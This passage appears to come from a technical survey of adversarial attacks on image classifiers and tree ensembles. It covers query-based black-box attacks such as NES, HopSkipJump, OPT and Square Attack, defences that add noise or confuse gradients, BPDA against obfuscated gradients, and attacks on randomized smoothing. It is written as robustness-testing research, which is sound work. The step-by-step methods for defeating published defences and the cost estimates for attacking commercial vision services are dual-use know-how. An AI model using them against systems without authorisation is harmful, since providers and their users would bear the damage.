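| 100 | 0.52 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 11,600 | 2,000 |

The number of queries each method needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Coordinate differences with a wide step need fewer queries in this example, but they fail when features interact, and this example has no interactions.

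This growth with the dimension d is general. Yu shows that, for a smooth f, an estimate from a single random direction has a squared length that averages (d + 2) times that of the true gradient, so nearly all of it is error when d is large. Compared with a search that uses exact gradients, the resulting search takes about d times as many steps on smooth convex problems and about d² times as many on convex problems with kinks. Yu advises students to use the method only if they have to.

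NES still works on images because an attack does not need an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network that takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Twenty-five pairs of queries give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.01, so to a first approximation each step gains 1% of what a step along the true gradient would. But the errors at different steps point in different directions and largely cancel, while the small gains add up over the course of an attack, which took a median of 231 steps.

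The tester can also search in fewer directions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched for a change on a coarse grid of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 87. The risk is that the smaller space contains no adversarial example, or none that the search can reach. For a photograph of a bagel, the attack failed on the coarse grid even when any wrong label would have counted as success. An attack aimed at the label "grand piano" succeeded when they refined the grid in stages to 128 × 128. Without the stages, it did not succeed within 20,000 iterations. They also concentrated queries on regions where the pixels had already changed most, which moved the first success from iteration 17,403 to 15,227.

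Accurate prior knowledge about the gradient also reduces the number of queries needed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe an attack by Brunner and co-authors that draws low-frequency noise and biases it towards the gradient of a substitute model. This attack needs far fewer queries than one that uses uninformed noise, but it depends on the substitute resembling the target.

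For tabular data, the simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to leave out the features an attacker cannot change. In Zaro's intrusion detectors, this reduces the features from 82 to 42 and the queries for one pass of coordinate differences from 164 to 84. Dimension is a much smaller problem for tabular data than for images.

### Shrinking the radius during the search

The best radius for a single split equals the distance to it, and that distance falls as the search advances. A radius that suits the start is therefore too large near the end. Xu (2026), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, proposes a method called GS-PowerHP that reduces the radius at every step. It maximises

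E[ exp(N · f(x + s_t u)) ], with s_t = s₀βᵗ + b.

Here t counts the steps, s₀ sets the starting radius, β is a number slightly below 1, and b is a floor. The exponential gives more weight to the best samples. With N = 8, a sample whose f is higher by 0.1 counts 2.2 times as much. This pulls the surrogate's peak towards the highest point of f and away from broad areas of moderately high values. If the model returns only 0 or 1, the weighting doesn't change the direction of the surrogate's gradient, because exp(Nf) then equals 1 + (eᴺ − 1)f. It only makes the gradient longer.

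Xu argues for shrinking the radius because a larger fixed radius takes fewer steps to reach a flat point of the surrogate, but a smaller radius puts the surrogate's peak closer to the true peak.

In the main test, Xu attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 100 ImageNet photographs of 150,528 pixel values each. Each attack tried to make the network choose the label it had considered least likely. Each smoothing method had 3,000 steps of ten samples each. GS-PowerHP used s₀ = 0.1, β = 0.999 and b = 0, so the radius fell to 0.037 after 1,000 steps and 0.005 at the end.

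| Method | Radius | Exponential weighting | Success | Mean L2 size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-PowerHP | shrinking | yes | 78% | 35.8 |
| GS-PowerOpt | fixed | yes | 47% | 36.5 |
| ZO-SLGHd | shrinking | no | 67% | 28.1 |
| ZO-SGD | fixed | no | 80% | 180 |
| Square Attack | none | no | 100% | 49.9 |

ZO-SGD matches GS-PowerHP's success rate only with changes five times as large. The comparison with GS-PowerOpt is the most informative, because it differs from GS-PowerHP mainly in how the smoothing radius is scheduled. When Xu repeated this comparison with randomly chosen settings shared by both methods, the shrinking radius again had the higher success rate, 80% to 61%. On two sets of smaller images, both methods succeeded almost every time.

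In that repeat, however, the fixed radius was always set to the other method's starting value. In the main test, Xu tuned the fixed radius over only two values, 0.1 and 0.05. A smaller fixed radius might have closed part of the gap. A separate test on a function with two peaks supports the schedule more directly. Shrinking the radius gradually gave much better solutions than keeping it small from the start or keeping it large throughout.

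Square Attack, the random search from the phishing test, succeeded on every image. Its changes were about 40% larger than GS-PowerHP's, and Xu lists it only as a reference because its objective and stopping rule are different. For a tester who only needs to know whether an adversarial example exists within a limit, Square Attack looks like the better choice on these images.

Xu's convergence proof does not cover trees. It assumes that f is continuous and Lipschitz, has a single highest point and falls without limit far from it. A tree's output is bounded, has jumps and takes its highest value over a whole box. The proof uses the Lipschitz assumption to limit how much the surrogate can change when the radius shrinks. That change is finite anyway if the output is bounded and the floor b is positive, so this part of the proof can probably be repaired. But the claim that the search ends near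 the highest point of f has no obvious counterpart for a tree. Even Xu's image attacks fall outside the theory, because the proof requires a positive b and unscaled steps, while the attacks set b to 0 and rescale every step to a fixed length.

The rescaling would matter on a plateau. If all ten samples return the same answer, their weights are equal and the estimate is just the average of ten random vectors. Rescaling turns that average into a full step in a random direction, whereas NES with paired samples would not move. Random steps can be useful, like the noise in STA, but they are unrelated to the model's slope. The schedule also shrinks the radius at a fixed rate, whatever the queries return. With β = 0.999, a radius of 1 falls to 0.25 in about 1,390 steps, and a search still one unit from the split by then gets no more information. On a tree, it seems safer to shrink the radius only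 while the noisy copies still return a mixture of answers.

### When the model returns only labels

The gradient identity works on labels as well as on scores. The one-split tree returns only 0 or 1, and 100 queries were enough to estimate its slope. But if every noisy copy of x gets the correct label, the estimate contains no information, so label-only attacks start from a misclassified input.

To get a score from labels, Ilyas and colleagues add uniform noise to 50 copies of a point and use the share that the model assigns the target label as a stand-in for that label's probability. NES then uses this share as f. Each gradient estimate takes 50 such scores, or 2,500 queries. The inner average seems wasteful because NES already averages over noise. Sending 2,500 independently perturbed copies and weighting each label by its own u would estimate the slope of much the same surrogate with less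 error.

HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright propose, makes each label more informative by asking for it at the boundary. Each round has three stages. A bisection between the current misclassified point and x finds a point x_t on the boundary. The attack then estimates the direction that leads deeper into the misclassified region:

(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

where φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, the B vectors u_b are random directions of length 1, and δ is the radius. In practice the attack subtracts the average label first, as a baseline. Finally it takes a step in that direction, shortens the step if the new point is not misclassified, and bisects back towards x.

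At the boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side, however small the radius is. In the running example, 50 pairs of normal noise at x = 5 estimate the slope with a relative error of 11% at any s. The error from x = 4 at s = 1 is 22%. The radius at the boundary can therefore be small enough to avoid all other thresholds.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the estimated direction approaches the gradient of the model's underlying score as δ shrinks. They assume that this gradient exists and changes gradually, which rules out trees. The estimate still makes sense for trees because a tree's boundary consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. If the noise doesn't reach the corners, symmetry makes the average direction exactly perpendicular to the face.

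Suppose the one-split tree has a second feature that it ignores, x is (4, 0), and the search has found the boundary point (5, 3), at a distance of 3.16. The estimated direction runs along the first feature. *PopSkipJump* (2021) sets the step length in round t to the current distance divided by √t, so the first step leads to (8.16, 3). The line from there back to x meets the boundary at (5, 0.72), at a distance of 1.23. If the estimated directions are exact, two more rounds reduce the distance to 1.07 and then 1.03, close to the minimum of 1. In a real ensemble, the same procedure can converge to one face while a closer misclassified box lies in another direction.

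*PopSkipJump* also lists the other schedules. The radius δ is the current distance divided by d, and the bisection stops when its interval is the distance divided by d^1.5. These schedules match because a random step of length δ typically moves only δ/√d towards a face, which equals the width of the final interval. For 82 features, each bisection takes about ten queries. The number of samples in round t grows with √t, so ten rounds, starting with 100 samples in the first, take about 2,250 queries for the directions and another 100 for the bisections.

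An older method, Boundary Attack, tries random moves along the boundary and discards those after which the model no longer gives the wrong label, whereas HopSkipJump uses both kinds of result. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump beat Boundary Attack and the Opt Attack described below against several defences on handwritten digits when all three used the same number of queries.

### Searching over directions

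*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng et al., 2018) turns the label into a continuous quantity in a different way. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from x to the first misclassified point along that direction. The attack, called OPT, looks for the direction that minimizes g.

In the two-feature example, the direction (1, t) meets the boundary at a distance of √(1 + t²). At t = 1 the distance is 1.41 and its slope with respect to t is 0.71, so turning the ray towards the first feature shortens the distance. The label jumps at the face, but the point where the ray meets the face moves gradually as the ray turns, which gives the search a usable slope even though the model has none. The distance function still has a kink where the ray moves from one face to another, a jump where the ray passes the corner of a leaf box, and no finite value in directions that never meet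 a misclassified point.

*BOSH* (2019) notes that NES and similar methods can minimise g. But each value of g takes a bisection. If ten queries locate the boundary closely enough, a gradient estimate from 20 directions takes about 200 queries. A later variant, Sign-OPT, only checks whether g is smaller in a slightly different direction, which takes one query. In the direction (1, 1), the distance to the boundary is 1.41. Going the same distance along (1, 0.9) puts the first feature at 5.05, which the tree misclassifies, so the boundary must be closer in the new direction.

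Cheng and colleagues applied OPT to gradient boosted trees, which they say no existing gradient-based attack could handle, even with white-box access. STA has since made such attacks possible for testers who can read the model, but OPT needs only labels. Cheng and colleagues also claim the first guaranteed convergence rate for a label-only attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that proofs for this type of search usually assume a smooth function. A tree's g has kinks and jumps, so the guarantee may not hold for trees.

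### How many queries the attacks take

| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, coarse grid | all scores | any wrong label | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| ZOO, refined grid | all scores | chosen label, one hard image | 1 of 1 | 3.9 million to first success |
| NES | all scores | chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | top label and its score | chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
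| NES | top label only | chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| GS-PowerHP | all scores | least likely label | 78% | 13,900 (mean, to smallest change) |
| Square Attack, in Xu's test | all scores | least likely label | 100% | 2,200 (mean) |

All of these query counts come from attacks on image networks, and the rows differ in the limit on changes to the image and in the point at which counting stops. Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The table is consistent with that, but they did not run the two attacks side by side, because ZOO minimises the L2 distance and theirs works within an L∞ limit.

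Removing the one available score and leaving only labels multiplies the median number of queries by 54. This is close to the 50 labels that the attack uses to rebuild each score, so most of the extra queries come from that rebuilding rather than from the use of labels itself. HopSkipJump and OPT are designed to avoid these extra queries. Xu's results suggest that progress since 2018 has been uneven. GS-PowerHP needs about as many queries as NES did, although its goal is harder and it is also designed to keep the change small, while random search needs far fewer.

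These query counts determine how much an attack costs and how long it takes. Ilyas and colleagues cited an image-classification service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median NES attack would cost about $22 with scores and $6,500 with labels only. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so those attacks would take about six minutes and 25 hours, respectively. Every attack in the table also sends many nearly identical inputs, which a provider may treat as fraud and respond to by blocking the sender.

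## Targets that add noise to their own answers

The query attacks described so far assume that a target model always gives the same answer to the same input. A provider can break this assumption by adding a little randomness to every input or score. This rarely changes the labels, so most users hardly notice. The noise affects attackers who estimate slopes much more, because their method subtracts two nearly equal scores, and even slight noise can be far larger than the difference.

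### The noise ratio

Suppose the target adds normal noise with standard deviation ν to every input before answering. The attacker queries x + su and x, where s is the smoothing radius, and divides the difference by s. If the output f is close to linear around x, with gradient g, the result is

[f(x + su + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / s ≈ g·u + (ν/s) · g·(v₁ − v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the target's own random draws. The attacker wants the first term, the slope along u, which has a standard deviation of ‖g‖, the length of the gradient. The second term is noise with a standard deviation of √2·(ν/s)·‖g‖. The noise is therefore √2·ν/s times as large as the signal, however steep the model is and however many features it has.

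NES used s = 0.001 on images. For a feature with a slope of 0.5, a step of that size changes the score by 0.0005. With ν = 0.02, each score varies by about 0.01 and the difference between two scores by 0.014, which is 28 times the signal. Averaging M repeats of each query divides the noise by √M, so the attacker needs about 800 repeats to make the noise as small as the signal. Raising s to 0.02 does nearly as well with no repeats, but the wider radius blurs the model more.

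Unlike with a linear model, an attacker on a tree already needs a wide radius to reach a split. If the target adds noise of size ν to the input, it combines with the attacker's own noise of size s, and the attacker estimates the gradient of the tree's average output over a radius of √(s² + ν²). In the running example, with a split at 5 and x = 4, noise of ν = 0.1 widens a radius of 1 to only 1.005. Noise of ν = 1 would widen it more, but it would also make the tree mislabel x = 4 in 16% of ordinary queries and smooth the tree's output, which the attacker would otherwise have to do.

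Noise on the scores can still hinder an attack on a forest. In the earlier forest, where crossing the split changes one vote in 100, noise of 0.01 on each score raises the error of a 100-query slope estimate from 22% to 47%.

### Random Noise Defense

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding normal noise to each input once, without changing the model. For Lipschitz models, its upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs is proportional to (1 + √2·ν/s)². This bound is about six times the undefended one when ν equals s, and about 860 times when ν is 20 times s. The paper also proposes fine-tuning the model on noisy images first, so that it tolerates a larger ν.

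The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They tuned each attack's radius and number of repeats to make it as strong as possible. Bandit is a relative of NES that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | NES fails | Bandit fails | Square Attack fails |
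|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

The noise alone lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points. Against Square Attack, it raises accuracy under attack from zero to about 7.4%, if the failure rates refer to images the model classifies correctly. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence does more good than harm only when more than one input in five is an attack. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about one in 40.

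Qin and colleagues argue that repeating queries helps attackers only a little. In a test with ν = 0.02 and s = 0.001, NES failed on 76.2% of ImageNet images with single queries and on 78.1% with ten repeats and the same total budget. Repeating queries did not help NES because ten repeats still leave the noise about nine times as large as the signal, and the attack can take only a tenth as many steps. But for Square Attack, which makes larger changes, ten repeats cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% on the same budget.

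Their theoretical argument is weaker. Their bound on the attacker's error contains a term that remains even with infinitely many repeats, but an upper bound can't show that the error stays large. With infinitely many repeats, the attacker would know the average output at every point exactly, and could attack that average like a model without noise.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested almost the same defence under the name Small Noise Defense. On ImageNet, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks, each with 20,000 queries, from 87.9% to 10.0%, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%. Noise hinders label-only attacks because they query inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small change is more likely to flip the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the noise changed about 25% of the labels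 during such attacks, compared with 2.1% on ordinary images.

Byun and colleagues also let HopSkipJump take a majority vote over repeated queries. With 200,000 queries on CIFAR-10, taking 20 votes per point raised the attack's success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%, but with 10,000 queries, taking five votes per point lowered it from 22.7% to 18.2%. Voting therefore helps attackers who can make many queries, so how well the noise protects a model depends on how many queries the provider allows.

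They correctly add that the average of noisy answers differs from the noiseless answer, but this difference need not mislead an attacker. In their example, where f is the sum of the squared features, the average is too high by the same amount everywhere, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another.

Input noise was a less effective defence in later tests. In the 2026 experiments described below, Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50 with noise of 0.01, using at most 1,000 queries and no repeats.

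### Label-only attacks that allow for noise

One wrong answer can make HopSkipJump's bisection discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. If the target flips 10% of its labels at random, a ten-query bisection gets ten correct answers only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers at each step reduces the error rate to 2.8% and raises the chance of ten correct results to 75%, but triples the number of queries.

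*PopSkipJump* measures the damage on handwritten digits. The table gives the median size of the change each attack needed, as an L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The paper's digit plots show distances roughly ten times as large, even without noise, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute distances.

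The adaptive version continually estimates where the boundary lies and how noisy the answers are near it. It sends each new query where the answer should be most informative, and stops when more queries would no longer save effort later. It then uses enough noisy copies to estimate the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. Flipping 10% of labels shrinks the average difference between the two sides by 20%, so estimating the direction takes about 1.56 times as many copies.

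With 10% of answers flipped, the adaptive version used about 37% more queries than plain HopSkipJump and fewer than half as many as the version with three votes. The adaptive version samples over a much wider radius, about 200 times as wide as HopSkipJump's for digits, which lowers the noise ratio.

The same study tested defences that add noise to the input, crop images at random or switch off random parts of the network. These defences added almost no robustness, because the attack still found changes about as small as on the noiseless model. But the number of queries could rise by orders of magnitude, reaching a million for one attack at high noise levels. At the price quoted earlier of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that would cost $2,400 per image. Noise can therefore protect a service that charges for or limits queries, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

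### Gradient confusion

Averaging removes random errors but leaves consistent ones. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, therefore propose a defence that returns the same misleading scores every time. For each query, the defended model does the following:

1. It computes the class probabilities and the Jacobian, a table of how fast each raw class score changes with each input feature.
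2. It computes the gradient of the attacker's usual objective, the leading class's probability minus the runner-up's.
3. It searches for altered probabilities that would make this gradient point as far as possible from its true direction. The total change over all classes should stay within 0.5.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and, if another class now leads, adjusts them so that the original label wins.

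Step 3 assumes that because the altered scores are close to the originals, they change with the input in nearly the same way. But functions with similar values can have very different slopes, as a hard tree and its smoothed surrogate do. The support for the defence therefore comes mainly from experiments.

Javeri and colleagues tested four score-based attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10. SignHunter searches for the sign of each slope, and BruSLe changes only a few pixels.

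| Defence | Ordinary accuracy lost (points) | Bandit, L∞ | Square, L∞ | SignHunter, L∞ | BruSLe, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 1.0 | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Score noise | 0.6 | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling | 0 | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 0.1 | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

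*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposed random scaling, which multiplies all raw scores by one random factor per query. AAA is a deterministic defence that makes the attacker's loss appear to rise in some places where it really falls. Gradient confusion was best in three of these four columns. On a vision transformer, a different type of image network, AAA did better against Square Attack, which succeeded 26.7% of the time against AAA and 33.8% against gradient confusion.

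A defence that looks strong against standard attacks may do worse when the attacker adapts to it. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked AAA by reversing the search direction whenever progress stopped, and accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Javeri and colleagues tried a similar reversal and, separately, averaging over ten repeats, both with Square Attack on the vision transformer. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images against AAA, 36.2% against random scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion.

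This comparison makes gradient confusion look stronger than it is, because sending the same query ten times to a deterministic defence returns the same answer each time and wastes nine queries. If the ordinary Square Attack's 33.8% comes from the same setup, as seems likely, it did better than either adaptation. That figure is only 2.4 points below the one for random scaling, and a test on 1,000 images can't reliably distinguish two defences that close.

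The explanation of why the defence works is also incomplete. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the misleading direction and the true one was about 25 to 28 degrees. A step that is 27 degrees off still makes 89% as much progress as a perfect one, and a random search would misjudge only about 15% of small moves. These errors seem too small to cut success from 99.4% to 30.7%, so some other effect of the altered scores probably contributes. Javeri and colleagues say that the angles do not establish the cause.

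The defence does not lower ordinary accuracy, but it makes the probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet, their total change averaged 0.58, above the intended limit of 0.5. Input noise changed them by an average of 0.11. A lender who sets interest rates from a model's probabilities would lose useful information even if every label stayed the same. The defence also adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

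The defence does not change the labels, so a label-only attack gets the same answers with or without it. In its current form, the defence also cannot work on a tree, because a tree's Jacobian is zero on every plateau. The provider could perhaps take slopes from a smoothed surrogate instead, but this is untested.

### When the tester can read the model

All of these defences hide information that a tester with white-box access already has. For a tree ensemble behind input noise, the tester can ignore the noise, soften the splits and run STA as usual. The adversarial example must then lie far enough past the boundary that the noise rarely moves it back across. In the running example with ν = 0.1, the target misclassifies x′ = 5.1 in 84% of queries and x′ = 5.3 in 99.9%.

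If the noise is inside a neural network, the tester can average the gradient over many draws. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that raising the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised defence's accuracy under attack by a further 6 to 19 points, depending on the tolerance. Byun and colleagues accept that small noise does not stop white-box attacks. They also found that the noise alone failed against an attack that combined queries with gradients from substitute models.

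Randomness can help an attacker who can resend an input. If an adversarial example works 10% of the time, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends that defences meant to withstand white-box attacks avoid randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

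A black-box attack on a noisy target may fail mainly because the query budget was too small, rather than because the model is robust. Testers can detect random scores by sending the same input several times, though this won't expose a deterministic defence such as gradient confusion. If the provider can switch the defence off, testing the model with and without it separates the model's own robustness from the protection the defence adds. Otherwise, the report should state the smoothing radius, the number of repeats and the total number of queries, and include a label-only attack designed for noise.

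Noise can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If an unaltered input gets a wrong label in 2% of queries, 150 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong label. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) therefore defines an adversarial example for a random classifier as an input misclassified with at least a set probability, such as 80%. A tester can apply this definition by sending each candidate many times and recording how often the target misclassifies it.

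## Differentiable stand-ins for parts of a network and for other models

In many neural networks, only one step blocks the gradient, such as a filter that rounds every pixel before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. The tester can then find a smooth stand-in for that step and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Models that decide by a vote or by looking up the nearest stored example need a different stand-in, but the tester again has to choose how smooth to make it.

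### The true step forwards, a smooth one backwards

To compute a gradient, a program runs the network forwards to get its output, then works back through the layers, multiplying their slopes together. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs a non-differentiable step unchanged on the forward pass and uses the slope of a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the step returns roughly what it receives, as rounding does, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1. The attack library *advertorch v0.1* (2019) includes a wrapper that makes this replacement in one line of code.

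Suppose a model rounds x to the nearest whole number r and then gives the wrong class a score of sigmoid(r − 4.8). At x = 4 the score is 0.31. The true gradient is zero, because a small change in x leaves r at 4. BPDA takes the classifier's slope at r = 4, which is 0.21, multiplies it by 1 instead of the rounding step's true slope of zero, and moves x upwards. The slope stays at 0.21 until x passes 4.5. Then r jumps to 5 and the score rises to 0.55, which makes x an adversarial example.

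The tester could also remove the rounding from both the forward and backward passes and attack sigmoid(x − 4.8). This works here, but the attack then uses the loss of a different model and computes the later layers' slopes at values those layers never receive in the original. Athalye and colleagues tested replacing the step in both passes on two of the defences they studied. It was completely ineffective against one and many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

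For trees, by contrast, the search may depend on softening both passes, as STA does. In the earlier case of ten splits on one path, hard splits on the forward pass would set every share to 0, which would make the gradient 0 too.

The identity can also point the wrong way. A network trained behind a rounding step has only ever seen whole numbers, so nothing in its training controls its slope between them. Suppose the score is

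0.3 − 0.25(r − 4) + 0.1 sin(2πr).

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the score is 0.55 at 3, 0.30 at 4 and 0.05 at 5. But the slope at each of these points is +0.38. BPDA therefore moves x upwards, where the score falls, and misses the adversarial examples just below 3.5. Averaging over noisy copies would find the right direction if the noise reached the neighbouring whole numbers, because it compares only scores the model can return.

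The identity's slope also doesn't depend on how close a feature is to its next jump. The slope is 1 both for a feature at 4.4, which has to move only 0.1 to change its rounded value, and for one at 4.0, which has to move 0.5. This does no harm under an L∞ limit, since every feature can move by the full tolerance, but under an L2 limit the search uses part of the allowed distance on features that will not reach a jump.

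If a model already has a usable gradient, a stand-in probably makes the attack worse. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested networks that imitate parts of the visual system on two images, and ordinary PGD always did better than PGD with an identity stand-in. The paper treats this as evidence against gradient masking. Two images is a very small sample, but the comparison is quick and any tester can run it.

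### Published defences that relied on a missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using BPDA and two other techniques. The table covers the main cases that used BPDA.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
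|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that record which levels it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For level k of l, the stand-in is min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which has a slope of 1 for levels below the pixel's value and 0 for the rest. (The paper rounds this function down to recover the encoding, but it has to be rounded up.) The approximation is crude because at 0.66 it gives no slope to the seventh level, which a small increase would switch on. The attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

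Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50% at the same tolerance, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The model with the encoding had trained only on adversarial examples from an attack that handled the encoding badly, and it did not learn to resist better attacks.

Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than it would with an exact gradient. It succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce.

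Several symptoms suggest that a step in the model is blocking the gradient. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack that only queries the model may do better than a white-box attack. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or the attack may fail on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Thermometer encoding showed a related symptom from the start, when its designers reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model.

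Sometimes the tester can delete the step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose last step computes log(exp(y)). This equals y, but the gradient the program computed was numerically unstable, and removing the step broke the defence.

### Votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier into a vote. The model adds normal noise of standard deviation ν to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the commonest label. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has p_B, no change with an L2 size below

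(ν/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 1.28ν. The model can only estimate these probabilities from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Each vote is a hard count, which a gradient search can't follow directly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attack the network's averaged probabilities instead. If F(z)_y is the probability that the network gives the true label y for a copy z, their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the x′ within the tolerance that maximises

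−log E[ F(x′ + νu)_y ],

where u is standard normal noise. An earlier attack had maximised E[ −log F(x′ + νu)_y ], with the logarithm inside the average, and it worked poorly.

Moving the logarithm inside the average can reverse the choice between two candidate adversarial inputs. Suppose there are two classes, and candidate A gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy. Candidate B gives it 0.7 on 90% of copies and one in a million on the rest. A is misclassified on every copy and B on only 10%. SmoothAdv takes the negative logarithm of the average probability, which scores A at 0.92 and B at 0.46, so it selects A. With the logarithm inside the average, the few extreme copies dominate and raise B's score to 1.70, while A's stays at 0.92, so the attack would select B.

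To estimate the gradient, the attack draws m noisy copies of the image, averages their predicted probabilities and differentiates the logarithm of that average. Salman and colleagues tested m from 1 to 128 on CIFAR-10 classifiers. With one copy, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD run on the network without the vote. The attack grew stronger as m increased to 128, with no noticeable gain beyond that. An attack with 20 steps and 128 copies takes 2,560 gradient computations per image. Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise at every step, which they expect to stabilise the search.

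This estimate is biased, as are the sampled tree gradients when the loss is nonlinear, but the bias mainly changes the length of a step, which PGD rescales anyway.

Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient from outputs alone, as NES does but without pairing the samples. This estimate is unbiased and can be used to attack the hard vote directly, but the attack was quite weak. They suspect high variance is the cause, and the number of input dimensions supports this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and even if the score were linear, an estimate from 128 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the true gradient.

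SmoothAdv alone is not enough to attack a vote over copies of a decision tree, because the average of many zero slopes is still zero. The tester would also have to soften the tree's splits, or else use only the model's outputs. Averaging should work for other kinds of vote as it does here. If a defence against stickers classifies many crops of a photograph and counts the labels, the tester can average the crops' probabilities. If a speech recogniser takes a vote among transcripts of noisy recordings, the tester can average the probability of one chosen transcript across the recordings.

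The result also depends on how many copies the target itself classifies. Salman and colleagues use 100,000. The model abstains when the vote is too close, and they count an abstention as an error, so a tester who uses fewer copies will measure a lower accuracy under the same attack.

Training networks on SmoothAdv's adversarial examples raised the share of CIFAR-10 images guaranteed to be labeled correctly under perturbations up to an L2 distance of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Using a larger number of noisy copies per gradient during training tended to raise the guaranteed accuracy further.

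### A network designed to have useless gradients

A k-winners-take-all network blocks the gradient on purpose, whereas most of these defences do so by accident. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1, a layer with values 3.0 and 2.9 outputs (3.0, 0). Raising the second value to 3.1 changes the output to (0, 3.1), so a small change in the input can switch on a different set of neurons. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around one image and found many jumps within a change of 0.1%. The network has a gradient between the jumps, but it describes the loss only in a tiny region.

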